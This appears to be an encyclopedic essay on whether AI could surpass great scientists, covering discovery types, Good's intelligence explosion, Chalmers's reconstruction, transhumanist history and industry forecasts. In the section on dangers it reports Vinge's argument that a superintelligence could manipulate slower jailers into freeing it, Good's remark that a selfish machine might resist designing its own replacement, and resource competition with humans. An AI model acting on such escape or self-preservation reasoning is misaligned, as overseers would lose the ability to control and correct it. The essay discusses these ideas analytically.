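# Whether machines could match and surpass the greatest human scientists, and what transhumanism makes of that goal

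## What it would mean to match or surpass the greatest scientists

Isaac Newton, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein are the usual standards of scientific greatness. Newton explained falling bodies and orbiting planets with one law of gravitation, Darwin explained the variety of living things through natural selection, and Einstein replaced Newton's gravity with a theory of curved space and time. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led researchers to ask whether a machine could match or surpass their work. Most of the debate concerns language models, programs that learn to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text and are then trained further to solve general problems. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" could arrive as early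 as 2026, though it might take much longer. Others doubt that such systems will develop fundamental new theories, or that science would gain much if they did.

### Results, methods and the place of people

To match Einstein could mean reaching results as good as his, or reaching them the way he did. In practice, a system can do the first without the second. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins more accurately than any method decades of human effort had produced, yet it offers no explicit formula for how proteins fold. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) liken such systems to Maya astronomy, which used cycles and correlations to forecast events in the sky very well, without laws of motion.

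Machines shouldn't have to meet a standard of method that people don't meet. James Clerk Maxwell first built his theory of the electromagnetic field on a mechanical picture of "molecular vortices". Physicists later discarded the vortices and kept the equations, which are no less respected for how he reached them. An odd route to a good theory shouldn't count against a machine either, though it is still evidence about what the machine is likely to manage next.

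Accelerating human scientists is different from replacing them. Acceleration means that AI makes scientists faster or more productive while people still supply steps that the work needs. Replacement means that AI does all of the work, including choosing the question, as well without human scientists as with them. The test is whether the science would get worse if the people were taken away.

By that standard, some highly automated research still counts as acceleration. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. It typically breaks a large objective into smaller ones, which it may hand to other agents. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, observes that where several agents share the work, the human scientist may do little more than set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. That small role is still necessary if a badly chosen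 objective would spoil the result. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to keep it, with machines exploring and executing at scale while human researchers remain central to framing problems and judging results.

Replacing scientists and matching the greatest of them are also independent achievements. Machines might take over all the work of an ordinary laboratory and never produce anything like relativity. Or a machine might produce a theory as important as relativity after a physicist had pointed it at the right puzzle.

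### Three kinds of discovery

Much of the disagreement about what AI has achieved arises because people use "discovery" for advances of very different sizes. Shalyt and colleagues, physicists at the Technion in Israel and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a rough way to sort them.

A new solution is an answer within known theory. One example is the Schwarzschild metric, which Karl Schwarzschild found by solving Einstein's existing equations of general relativity for the space and time around a single round mass. A new law is an equation or regularity that nobody had written down before, such as Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. One of them states that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. This rule fits the planets but doesn't explain why they follow it. A new framework is a new set of basic concepts or mathematics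 from which particular laws follow, and the standard example is general relativity itself.

For each kind, the physicists also list what AI has done. They list protein folding and weather prediction as new solutions, and a formula for the concentration of dark matter and results on how particles scatter as new laws. They put a question mark under new frameworks. They wrote in July 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI that November, but proving an old conjecture doesn't necessarily produce a new framework.

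The sorting is useful but imperfect, as its inventors admit. The Schwarzschild metric is technically one solution among many, yet it led physicists to black holes and changed how they understood general relativity. Other placements are debatable too. Shalyt and colleagues list the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the fundamental particles, beside Kepler's laws as a new law, but elsewhere in the paper they class it with relativity as a theory built on principles. A machine that came up with something as good as the Standard Model would count as having made the great leap under only one of these classifications.

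There are further difficulties outside physics. Darwin's theory contained almost no mathematics, so including him on the list requires counting new concepts as a framework. The physicists also give an example of a new framework from pure mathematics, a structure that unifies formulas for constants such as π. That example rests on a paper with "algorithm-assisted discovery" in its title, so computers have apparently already helped people develop at least one framework.

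### Deduction, induction and abduction

Critics who think machines will stop short of producing new frameworks usually argue in terms of three types of inference. Suppose you share a house with someone who eats at night. If you know that she always leaves crumbs and that she got up to eat last night, you can infer by deduction that there are crumbs in the kitchen. The conclusion of a deduction must be true if the premises are. If you have found crumbs after each of her last thirty midnight meals and conclude that she always leaves them, you are using induction, which generalises from observed cases. If you walk into the kitchen, find crumbs, a plate and an empty milk carton, and conclude that somebody got up for a snack, you are using abduction, which infers something that would explain what you see. The kitchen example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011),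 which adds that a burglar might have stopped to eat, so the conclusion is not guaranteed.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word, and he thought abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* records. On his account abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction draws consequences from it that someone can test, and induction delivers the verdict. (Philosophers today mostly use the word for something else, the business of judging which of several explanations is best. In the argument about AI it generally has Peirce's sense of inventing one.)

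Peirce also gave abduction a form. A surprising fact is observed; if some hypothesis were true, the fact would be no surprise; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand. Peirce's form describes when to take a guess seriously but not where guesses come from, which is what one would want to know about a machine.

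Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, restates the three inferences as ways of combining a rule, a case and a result. Deduction goes from rule and case to result, and induction from case and result to rule. Abduction goes from rule and result to a case, "or a new Rule", as Zahavy adds in brackets. The possibility of a new rule matters most to the question of matching Einstein, as two episodes from astronomy show. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently kept Newton's rule and guessed at a new case, an unseen planet pulling on Uranus. Astronomers soon found that planet, Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers again supposed that a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan, was responsible. But Vulcan doesn't exist. Newton's rule was wrong, and general relativity explains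 Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

Guessing that Vulcan existed was abduction just as much as guessing that Neptune did, so the ability to form hypotheses can't be all that separates Einstein from everyone else. A language model that guesses from an error message which line of code caused it has performed everyday abduction. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, denies that language models can perform abduction, but his claim is plausible only for cases where the explanation requires a rule that no one has yet stated. Shalyt and colleagues stress that Einstein started from abstract principles of symmetry, guessed at a theory that satisfied them, and looked to observation afterwards, so he didn't get his rule by studying Mercury.

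### Normal science, revolutions and what a computer can check

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, drew a related distinction between normal science and scientific revolutions in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In normal science, researchers share a paradigm: a body of theory, methods and model achievements that gives them puzzles and the tools to solve them. They expect to solve these puzzles with familiar methods. Puzzles that resist solution are anomalies, which scientists ignore or explain away for as long as they can. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and a rival may replace it, in what is called a paradigm shift or scientific revolution.

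According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that scientific revolutions differ in kind from normal science. If so, a machine could not produce a revolution just by solving the puzzles of normal science faster. He also held that no rules exist for weighing one puzzle against another, so reason alone never forces scientists to adopt a particular new paradigm. That would make revolutionary work hard to grade, and hard to train a machine to do. Kuhn may have drawn the line too sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes that scholars still dispute whether any revolution strictly fits his description, though most agree that some developments transformed their fields.

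Marking is far easier in mathematics, thanks in part to Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A computer accepts a proof written in Lean, whether by a person or a machine, only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a fluent argument can't conceal a false step. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms, but it wasn't designed to detect when the axioms themselves need replacing. They expect it to work for new solutions and new laws, but to fall short for new frameworks.

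### Four ways to surpass a person

Forecasts of machine science tend to group together several advantages that help science in different ways. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's prediction that by about 2027 computing clusters could run millions of copies of an AI, each at superhuman speed, like a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. This prediction combines speed, numbers and knowledge, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI adds intelligence.

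The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. He distinguishes forms of it by speed, numbers and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, illustrates these with a baker who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

The scientific value of greater speed depends on the quality of the mind being sped up. Einstein needed about seven years to get from special to general relativity, and a mind of his quality running a hundred times faster would need less than four weeks. But the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A typical physicist might well not arrive at general relativity even in seven hundred years.

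More copies help when the work divides into parts. In the guide's example, a person who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), argues more carefully that even if many agents can't solve a single problem faster, they can work on many different problems at once. It is doubtful that more researchers would mean more scientists like Newton. One commenter on the guide pointed out that Europe had under 200 million people in 1700, and far fewer scholars than today, and still had Newton. Others answered that the early scientists took the easiest great problems. Smith quotes Joseph-Louis Lagrange making the same point, that "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish". One participant conceded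 that no available evidence could decide between the explanations. Under either one, the number of researchers is a poor guide to how many frameworks will appear.

Smith treats wider knowledge as a separate advantage, though Bostrom does not list it separately among his forms of superintelligence. A human scientist takes decades to train and then years to reach the edge of a field, while an AI system can absorb a whole literature quickly. This should help most when a problem requires knowledge from another discipline.

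Bostrom's term for having better ideas is "quality", by which he means thinking that people can't do in practice at any speed, just as other animals can't do ours. Having more ideas doesn't necessarily mean having better ones. Shalyt and colleagues remark that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", and that the scarce skill is judging which new ideas are worth pursuing. Good physicists rely on an intuition for this that they rarely write down, so machines have little to learn it from. Max Planck showed something like this judgment. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, recalls that Planck had a formula for the radiation of hot bodies that agreed well with experiment, and that he kept asking what explained it until he arrived at the idea that energy comes in discrete units.

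Being "greater than Einstein" therefore requires better ideas. Speed, copies and knowledge can make up for a lack of them only where there is an easy and reliable way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Lean provides this for proofs, so a vast number of fast, mostly mediocre attempts can produce a theorem that no person could reach. Nobody has anything comparable for new frameworks in physics or biology. But Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For instance, a large and fast enough population of ordinary machine researchers might design a machine with better ideas than their own.

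### Where the views part

Five views dominate the argument. Transhumanists, who hold that humanity can and should use technology to go beyond its biological limits, think greater minds are worth building. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Forecasters such as Amodei expect machines to outdo the best human scientists soon. Zahavy argues that present language models lack the creative step behind new theories. Shalyt and colleagues agree that something is still missing, though they see no fundamental limit on machine creativity. A fourth view is that experiments, more than intelligence, limit how fast discoveries are made. The fifth is that science is a form of human understanding, which machines can't have on our behalf.

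Transhumanism is largely a claim about what is worth wanting, and someone could accept it while doubting every forecast. The forecasters and those who see a missing step disagree about what machines can do, and evidence can change their minds, such as the result of an "Einstein test" that gives a machine only what was known before a great discovery to see whether it makes the discovery. People who put experiments first can grant machines unlimited speed, numbers, knowledge and insight, and still expect them to wait for cells to grow and telescopes to be built. Those who identify science with understanding would not be persuaded even by a machine that passed every test. Shalyt and colleagues raise the case that would trouble this last group most, in which machines make discoveries in a new kind of mathematics that they can share with one another but cannot explain to us.

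## The transhumanist case for building greater minds

The hope for minds greater than the best human scientists is older than the electronic computer. Three British scientists set out most of the idea between the 1920s and the 1950s, and they expected such minds to come from improving human beings. From the late 1950s others began to expect them to be machines instead, and transhumanists have disagreed ever since about whether to want improved humans or superior machines.

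### Haldane, Bernal and Huxley

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's short book *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1924) grew out of a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1923. He predicted that people would still revere Einstein after they had forgotten the politicians and generals of the day. But he thought biology was now the most interesting science, and that biologists would eventually apply it to people. The book includes an imaginary essay from the future, in which scientists grow the first child outside the womb in 1951. Later, only a small, carefully chosen minority become the parents of each generation, and each generation surpasses the last, producing more first-class music and committing fewer thefts. This is eugenics, the selective breeding of people, and Haldane admitted that such methods of reproduction would be intolerable under the existing relations between classes and sexes.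 He also hoped to improve individuals directly, for instance with a drug that would stimulate the imagination and have fewer after-effects than alcohol.

Haldane wrote that "there will be more Darwins", meaning people whose strongest passion is reason. He didn't expect breeding to produce them, but thought more would appear as it became clear that reason could change the world as much through science as through politics. On this view, the supply of great scientists depends partly on what able people choose to do.

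The physicist J. D. Bernal went much further in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He thought that human beings, who had developed intelligence to survive, might come to "live to think instead of thinking to live". The body would then be mostly a burden, he argued, since a civilised worker's limbs used nine-tenths of the energy in his food. After a person had lived an ordinary life for 60 to 120 years, surgeons would move the brain into a short cylinder, keep it supplied with blood and connect its nerves to instruments. Bernal described in detail a version "mechanized for scientific rather than aesthetic purposes", with telescopes and microscopes for eyes, chemical detectors for a nose, and manipulators that worked at a great distance. Several such brains could then link up to share memories and form a compound mind that would outlive its members.

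Bernal took this seriously partly because he worried about the supply of scientists. Theoretical science needed ever more first-class minds, and there might be too few people able to make any progress on the deeper problems, even if schools could produce "ten genii where one grew before". He couldn't tell whether this shortage would happen, but he guessed that better theories and notation would make nature look simpler, as they had in the past.

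Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, gave the movement its name in a short essay, *Transhumanism* (1957). He defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Great men of the past, he wrote, had given only "Pisgah glimpses" of what people could understand or create, as Moses saw the promised land from Mount Pisgah without entering it. Huxley wanted ordinary men and women to realise those possibilities through education, better surroundings and techniques of spiritual development, without surgery. He called human life so far "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance", and he valued true understanding as an end in itself as well as a tool.

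Science was central for all three because it was both the means and a large part of the end. Physiology and psychology would show how to improve people, and improved people would use their abilities to understand the world. If those people also did better physiology and psychology, each improvement would help produce the next.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good moved this feedback from people to machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which "all the problems of science and technology" would pass to machines and people would no longer need to work. The version that became famous appeared six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

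1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that they could control it.

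The step from the third line to the fourth needs more than Good wrote down, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap by arguing that a machine better than people at design can produce a better machine than the best one people can produce. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than that best machine, so it can produce something better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

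The first line of Good's argument only defines an ultraintelligent machine, and gives no reason to think that anyone can build one. Good thought that building one would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He considered the machines of his day faster and more accurate than people, but gave people "the advantage in imagination". By his definition, an ultraintelligent machine must surpass Einstein at physics before the intelligence explosion starts. His argument therefore can't show that machines will get as far as Einstein, only what might happen if they did.

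### The singularity and superintelligence

Good's argument found its main audience outside universities. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made it the core of what he called the singularity, the point at which minds greater than ours take over the direction of progress and human forecasts stop working. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) explains the importance of intelligence by comparing human thought with natural selection. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which can test a change only by letting animals live or die with it. Vinge expected minds that ran such tests even faster to make an equally large difference. Without greater minds, he thought, technology would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

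He listed four ways to get such minds: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close connections between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building an artificial one, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human being. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

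Other writers of the period leaned towards one route or another. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from exponential trends in many technologies that a singularity would come before the middle of the century (summarised in Bostrom 2009). He expected people to take part by merging with their machines, and still did in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he looked forward to connecting the brain to computers that would extend its thinking.

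Bostrom's definition of superintelligence goes back to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which lists scientific creativity first among the fields in which such an intellect must far outdo the best human brains, followed by general wisdom and social skills. A machine that proved theorems faster than any mathematician but never had a fruitful new idea would not qualify. In a *FAQ* of the same year, Bostrom added that a superintelligence need not be conscious. He also wrote that it could be a digital computer, a network, or "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry", which leaves open whether the greatest future scientists will be people.

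The movement also agreed on a public statement in 1998, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), written by a group of more than twenty people that included Bostrom. Humanity+ adopted a modified version in 2009. In the current wording, which the *Transhumanist Declaration on Human Potential* reproduces, transhumanists look forward to overcoming ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and confinement to the Earth. Bostrom (1998) made the underlying claim explicit in *What is Transhumanism?*, writing that transhumanists think human nature can change as well as society, whereas most political thinking treats human nature as fixed and asks how to arrange society around it.

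### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers wanted to see exactly what someone must deny in order to reject Good's conclusion. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" was his term for superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

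1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. He suggested reading "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision to stop.

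Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain wouldn't really understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

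The second premise depends on how AI arrives, because only some methods of creating intelligence are easy to extend. Parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at conceiving them, and a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary mind. But once machine learning, the method that produced today's language models, yields a system as intelligent as a person, researchers can improve the learning method or train for longer and expect something more intelligent.

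Good's feedback enters in the third premise. Suppose that each machine can build a successor that is more intelligent by a fixed ratio, which Chalmers calls δ. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, δ is 1.1 and a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The argument depends on the ratio staying the same or growing. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

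### Where the argument can fail

Returns to intelligence may diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent increase that leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total increase never gets much above 21 per cent, however many generations follow. This would not be the intelligence explosion Good predicted, but there might still be a machine somewhat better at physics than anyone who has ever lived, since that doesn't require superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

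Chalmers thinks that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, though he leans towards expecting the opposite. Among people, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. That comparison is rather weak evidence, because Turing built on the mathematics and engineering of many others, and we can't infer from a gap between two people what the next step beyond Turing would bring. It is also unclear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Chalmers points out that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our ordinary judgments of who is more intelligent, which come from comparing people with each other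 and with animals.

Extra speed could make up for some of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 1996 that machines designing faster computers would need two years for the first doubling of speed, one year for the next, then six months. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total, though physics would cut it short. Chalmers thinks a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind that ran fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life would ever arrive at a human insight.

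A more basic objection is that the ability to design minds may not grow with intelligence. Einstein's gift for physics doesn't suggest that he could have designed a better Einstein. Chalmers answers by dropping general intelligence from the argument. He says the explosion needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, where better programmers build still better programmers. Whether scientific ability explodes too depends on whether it rises with programming ability. He considers that a real question, though he finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with programming ability than that happiness would.

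The link can also be indirect, since a system that is superb at programming but poor at physics might still build one that is good at physics. Zahavy denies that language models can make the creative leap behind a new theory. He could accept an explosion in programming and still expect it to produce no new frameworks, but only if he also held that the resulting systems couldn't build anything able to make that leap. That is a much stronger claim than one about present language models.

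Finally, machines or people might be able to continue the process but not do so. Disasters or energy shortages could interrupt it, and governments could forbid it. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers thinks that motivational obstacles, which a prediction based only on machines' abilities would miss, are the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

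### Enhanced people or successors

In the enhancement strand of transhumanism, people surpass Einstein by improving their own brains or merging with machines. Haldane, Huxley and Kurzweil belong mainly to this strand, as does most of Bernal's book. In the successor strand, the greatest minds are machines rather than enhanced people. Good's argument concerns successors, and Moravec embraced them. Vinge was drawn to both strands. He imagined a universe full of obedient and benevolent gods, and added that he might wish to become one himself.

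Chalmers doubts that enhancement could remain a separate path for long. Biological brains are slow, and their structure probably limits what they can think, so machines that contain no brain would eventually surpass them. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) concludes that people who wanted to keep up would probably have to give up their biological core. They could replace the brain part by part, or scan it into a computer and then improve the result. If Einstein had done this, people who think a person survives the process would call the result an enhanced Einstein, while others would call it a successor with Einstein's memories. The two strands describe the same machine differently because they disagree about personal identity.

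They also disagree about what made Einstein's work valuable. Huxley thought understanding was good for the people who have it, and he wanted to cure human ignorance. A machine that understood the universe but left people as ignorant as before would not have done that. Someone in the successor strand can reply that what matters is that the understanding exists and keeps growing. Moravec sees machines as our children, and parents don't usually count it as a loss when a child outdoes them.

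Chalmers distinguishes between how good a future would be for oneself and the people one cares about, and how good it would be from a neutral point of view. He thinks it plausible that replacing all humans with machines would be bad in the personal sense. It could still be good in the neutral sense if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Bernal took roughly this neutral view when he foresaw a new form of life that "conserves none of the substance and all the spirit" of the old.

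The comparison with children is persuasive only if the machines inherit something from us. Chalmers expects simulated or enhanced people to start with human values, faults included. A machine built from scratch would have whatever values its designers managed to give it. If the designers valued scientific progress and passed that value on, each generation of machines might pass it to the next, and a great deal of science would follow. If they failed, the successors might have no more connection with us than an alien species would, and it would be strange to take comfort in their achievements.

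Enhancement can leave people behind too. Bernal supposed that perhaps 10 per cent of the population, the scientists and those who thought like them, would transform themselves and leave for space. Everyone else would stay on Earth, possibly in a "human zoo" so well run that they wouldn't know they were in it. Bernal saw two obstacles to this split but expected both to weaken with time. Science needed recruits and technical help from the rest of society, and scientists felt they belonged to humanity and would find the idea shocking. It would make little difference to the people in the zoo whether the greater minds had once been human.

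### The moral case and the warnings

The moral case starts from harms that nearly everyone recognises. Bostrom writes that the movement's aims include eradicating disease, eliminating unnecessary suffering, greatly extending healthy life, and increasing people's intellectual, physical and emotional capacities. Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983), which she has revised several times since, treats ageing as a disease. Earlier writers differed over how far to go. Haldane wanted to abolish disease so that death would come like sleep at the end of a completed life. Bernal thought that a brain in a cylinder might live for three hundred or even a thousand years, and that a compound mind might never die.

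Transhumanists value greater intelligence because it would help with all their other aims. Every invention and scientific theory has had to come from a human mind, as Bostrom observes, so better minds should speed up work on every disease at once. He also points out that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, isn't a constant of nature. If ageing will kill everyone now alive unless science advances quickly, there is a strong reason to hurry.

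The arguments from disease and ignorance, however, support different plans. Patients don't usually mind who discovered their cure, so the argument from disease supports whatever route is fastest, which may well be machines. The argument from ignorance, at least in Huxley's form, supports human enhancement, because its goal is for people to understand more. A transhumanist who cares about both problems could want machines to cure diseases first and people to catch up afterwards, but that plan works only if the machines leave people able to catch up.

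Writers in this tradition have worried about the dangers almost from the beginning. Haldane considered the objection that man armed with science is "like a baby with a box of matches". He answered that the dangers would force people to improve their morals, but admitted that nobody could tell whether they would survive their new powers. Good wrote in 1959 that the intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He nevertheless began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations of the passage sometimes leave out.

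Vinge thought that such a machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He didn't believe that anyone could keep it locked up. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you did, he argued, over the years you would surely find some "helpful advice" that led them to set you free. Building strict rules into the machine's mind would not solve the problem either, in his view, because the rules would make it less capable and competition would favour machines without them. In his argument about confinement, Vinge assumed but did not show that the machine would want to get out.

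Yudkowsky's side of the movement tried to explain why a machine might be dangerous without hating anyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that aimed to make an intelligence explosion go well. The institute dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and saw the danger in AIs that are indifferent to people and may compete for the scarce resources people need to survive. Even a machine devoted entirely to physics could be dangerous in this way if it needed the energy and materials that people live on, and its scientific brilliance would increase the danger.

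Bostrom reached a similar view after helping to write the Declaration. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he became a transhumanist about two decades before his book *Superintelligence* made his warnings widely known. He compares people with gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer related species, and likens humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". Both he and Yudkowsky still believed that greater minds could bring enormous benefits. They feared the machines because they took Good's argument seriously, the same reason that others longed for them. If returns to intelligence diminish early, much of the danger they describe goes away, along with much of the promise.

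## The case that machines will outdo the best human scientists

People can expect machines to surpass Einstein without wanting that to happen or holding transhumanist values, because the expectation is a forecast about technology. Its best-known supporters lead the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They see results before outsiders do, but they also gain when investors believe them, so their reasons deserve more attention than the dates they predict.

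### What the forecasters predict

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that could out-think Nobel Prize winners, use a computer as a person does, work alone on a task for weeks, and direct laboratory experiments through people or robots. Millions of copies would each run 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he counts creativity as part of their intelligence.

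In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. A month later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90 per cent sure of getting the country of geniuses within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about upheavals such as a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. The other half was about work whose results are hard to check. In November 2026 he repeated that powerful AI, working with people, could fit a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. But he also said that "all we have are early results", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*

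Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with every cognitive ability that people have. The heise article *Google DeepMind CEO* reported from Davos that he thinks AGI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, like a new Einstein, and not just solve an equation or prove a conjecture. At the time, he expected AGI in five to ten years. By June 2026 he was saying three to five years, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal two to three, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻.

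It cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis also runs, as one reason for the latest change. That is rather weak support for a forecast about a new Einstein, since a better drug is a new solution within known biology. Hassabis also hopes to work out the next level of physics with his AGI and some great human scientists, so he seems to imagine people still taking part.

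OpenAI has a narrower target, which a system could meet without ever having an original idea about physics. By March 2028, the company wants an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to improve AI and make it safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Unlike the intern, the researcher would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

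### Brains are physical

Einstein's brain was a physical object, and it invented general relativity. So at least one arrangement of matter can do that, and it would be odd if evolution had found the only kind that can. Chalmers makes a version of this argument when he argues that engineers could eventually simulate a brain.

The best-known attempt to show that machines face a barrier comes from mathematical logic. It starts with a formal system F, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. The argument assumes that F includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F proved G, it could also confirm by calculation that the proof exists, which amounts to proving the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent.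 A consistent F therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this result separates minds from machines. The theorems a machine can produce are those of some system F. The machine can't prove its own G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Since this works against any machine, Lucas concluded that the mind isn't one. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and suspected that this process involves quantum gravity.

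Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it. Hilary Putnam pointed out that the person has shown only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that too. To show that G itself is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent, which nobody could check for a system as complicated as a mathematician's whole mind. People misjudge consistency even in much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

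Gödel's theorem also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves. Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and a machine could do the same. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did: either the mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

Even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on science, because Einstein didn't need to recognise the Gödel statement of his own mind to find relativity. Penrose also agrees that brains are physical, so even if he is right about them, engineers might still build a device that uses the same physics, though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer. I see no barrier in principle, but that doesn't show when such a machine might be built, or give any reason to think that language models are the right kind.

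### From average to Einstein

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that machines could go from ordinary to extraordinary intelligence very quickly. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he argued, the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, although people tend to picture them at opposite ends. Human brains share one basic design and are all roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's. A machine that moved up the scale at a steady pace would spend a long time below the human level, then pass Einstein soon after it passed the average person.

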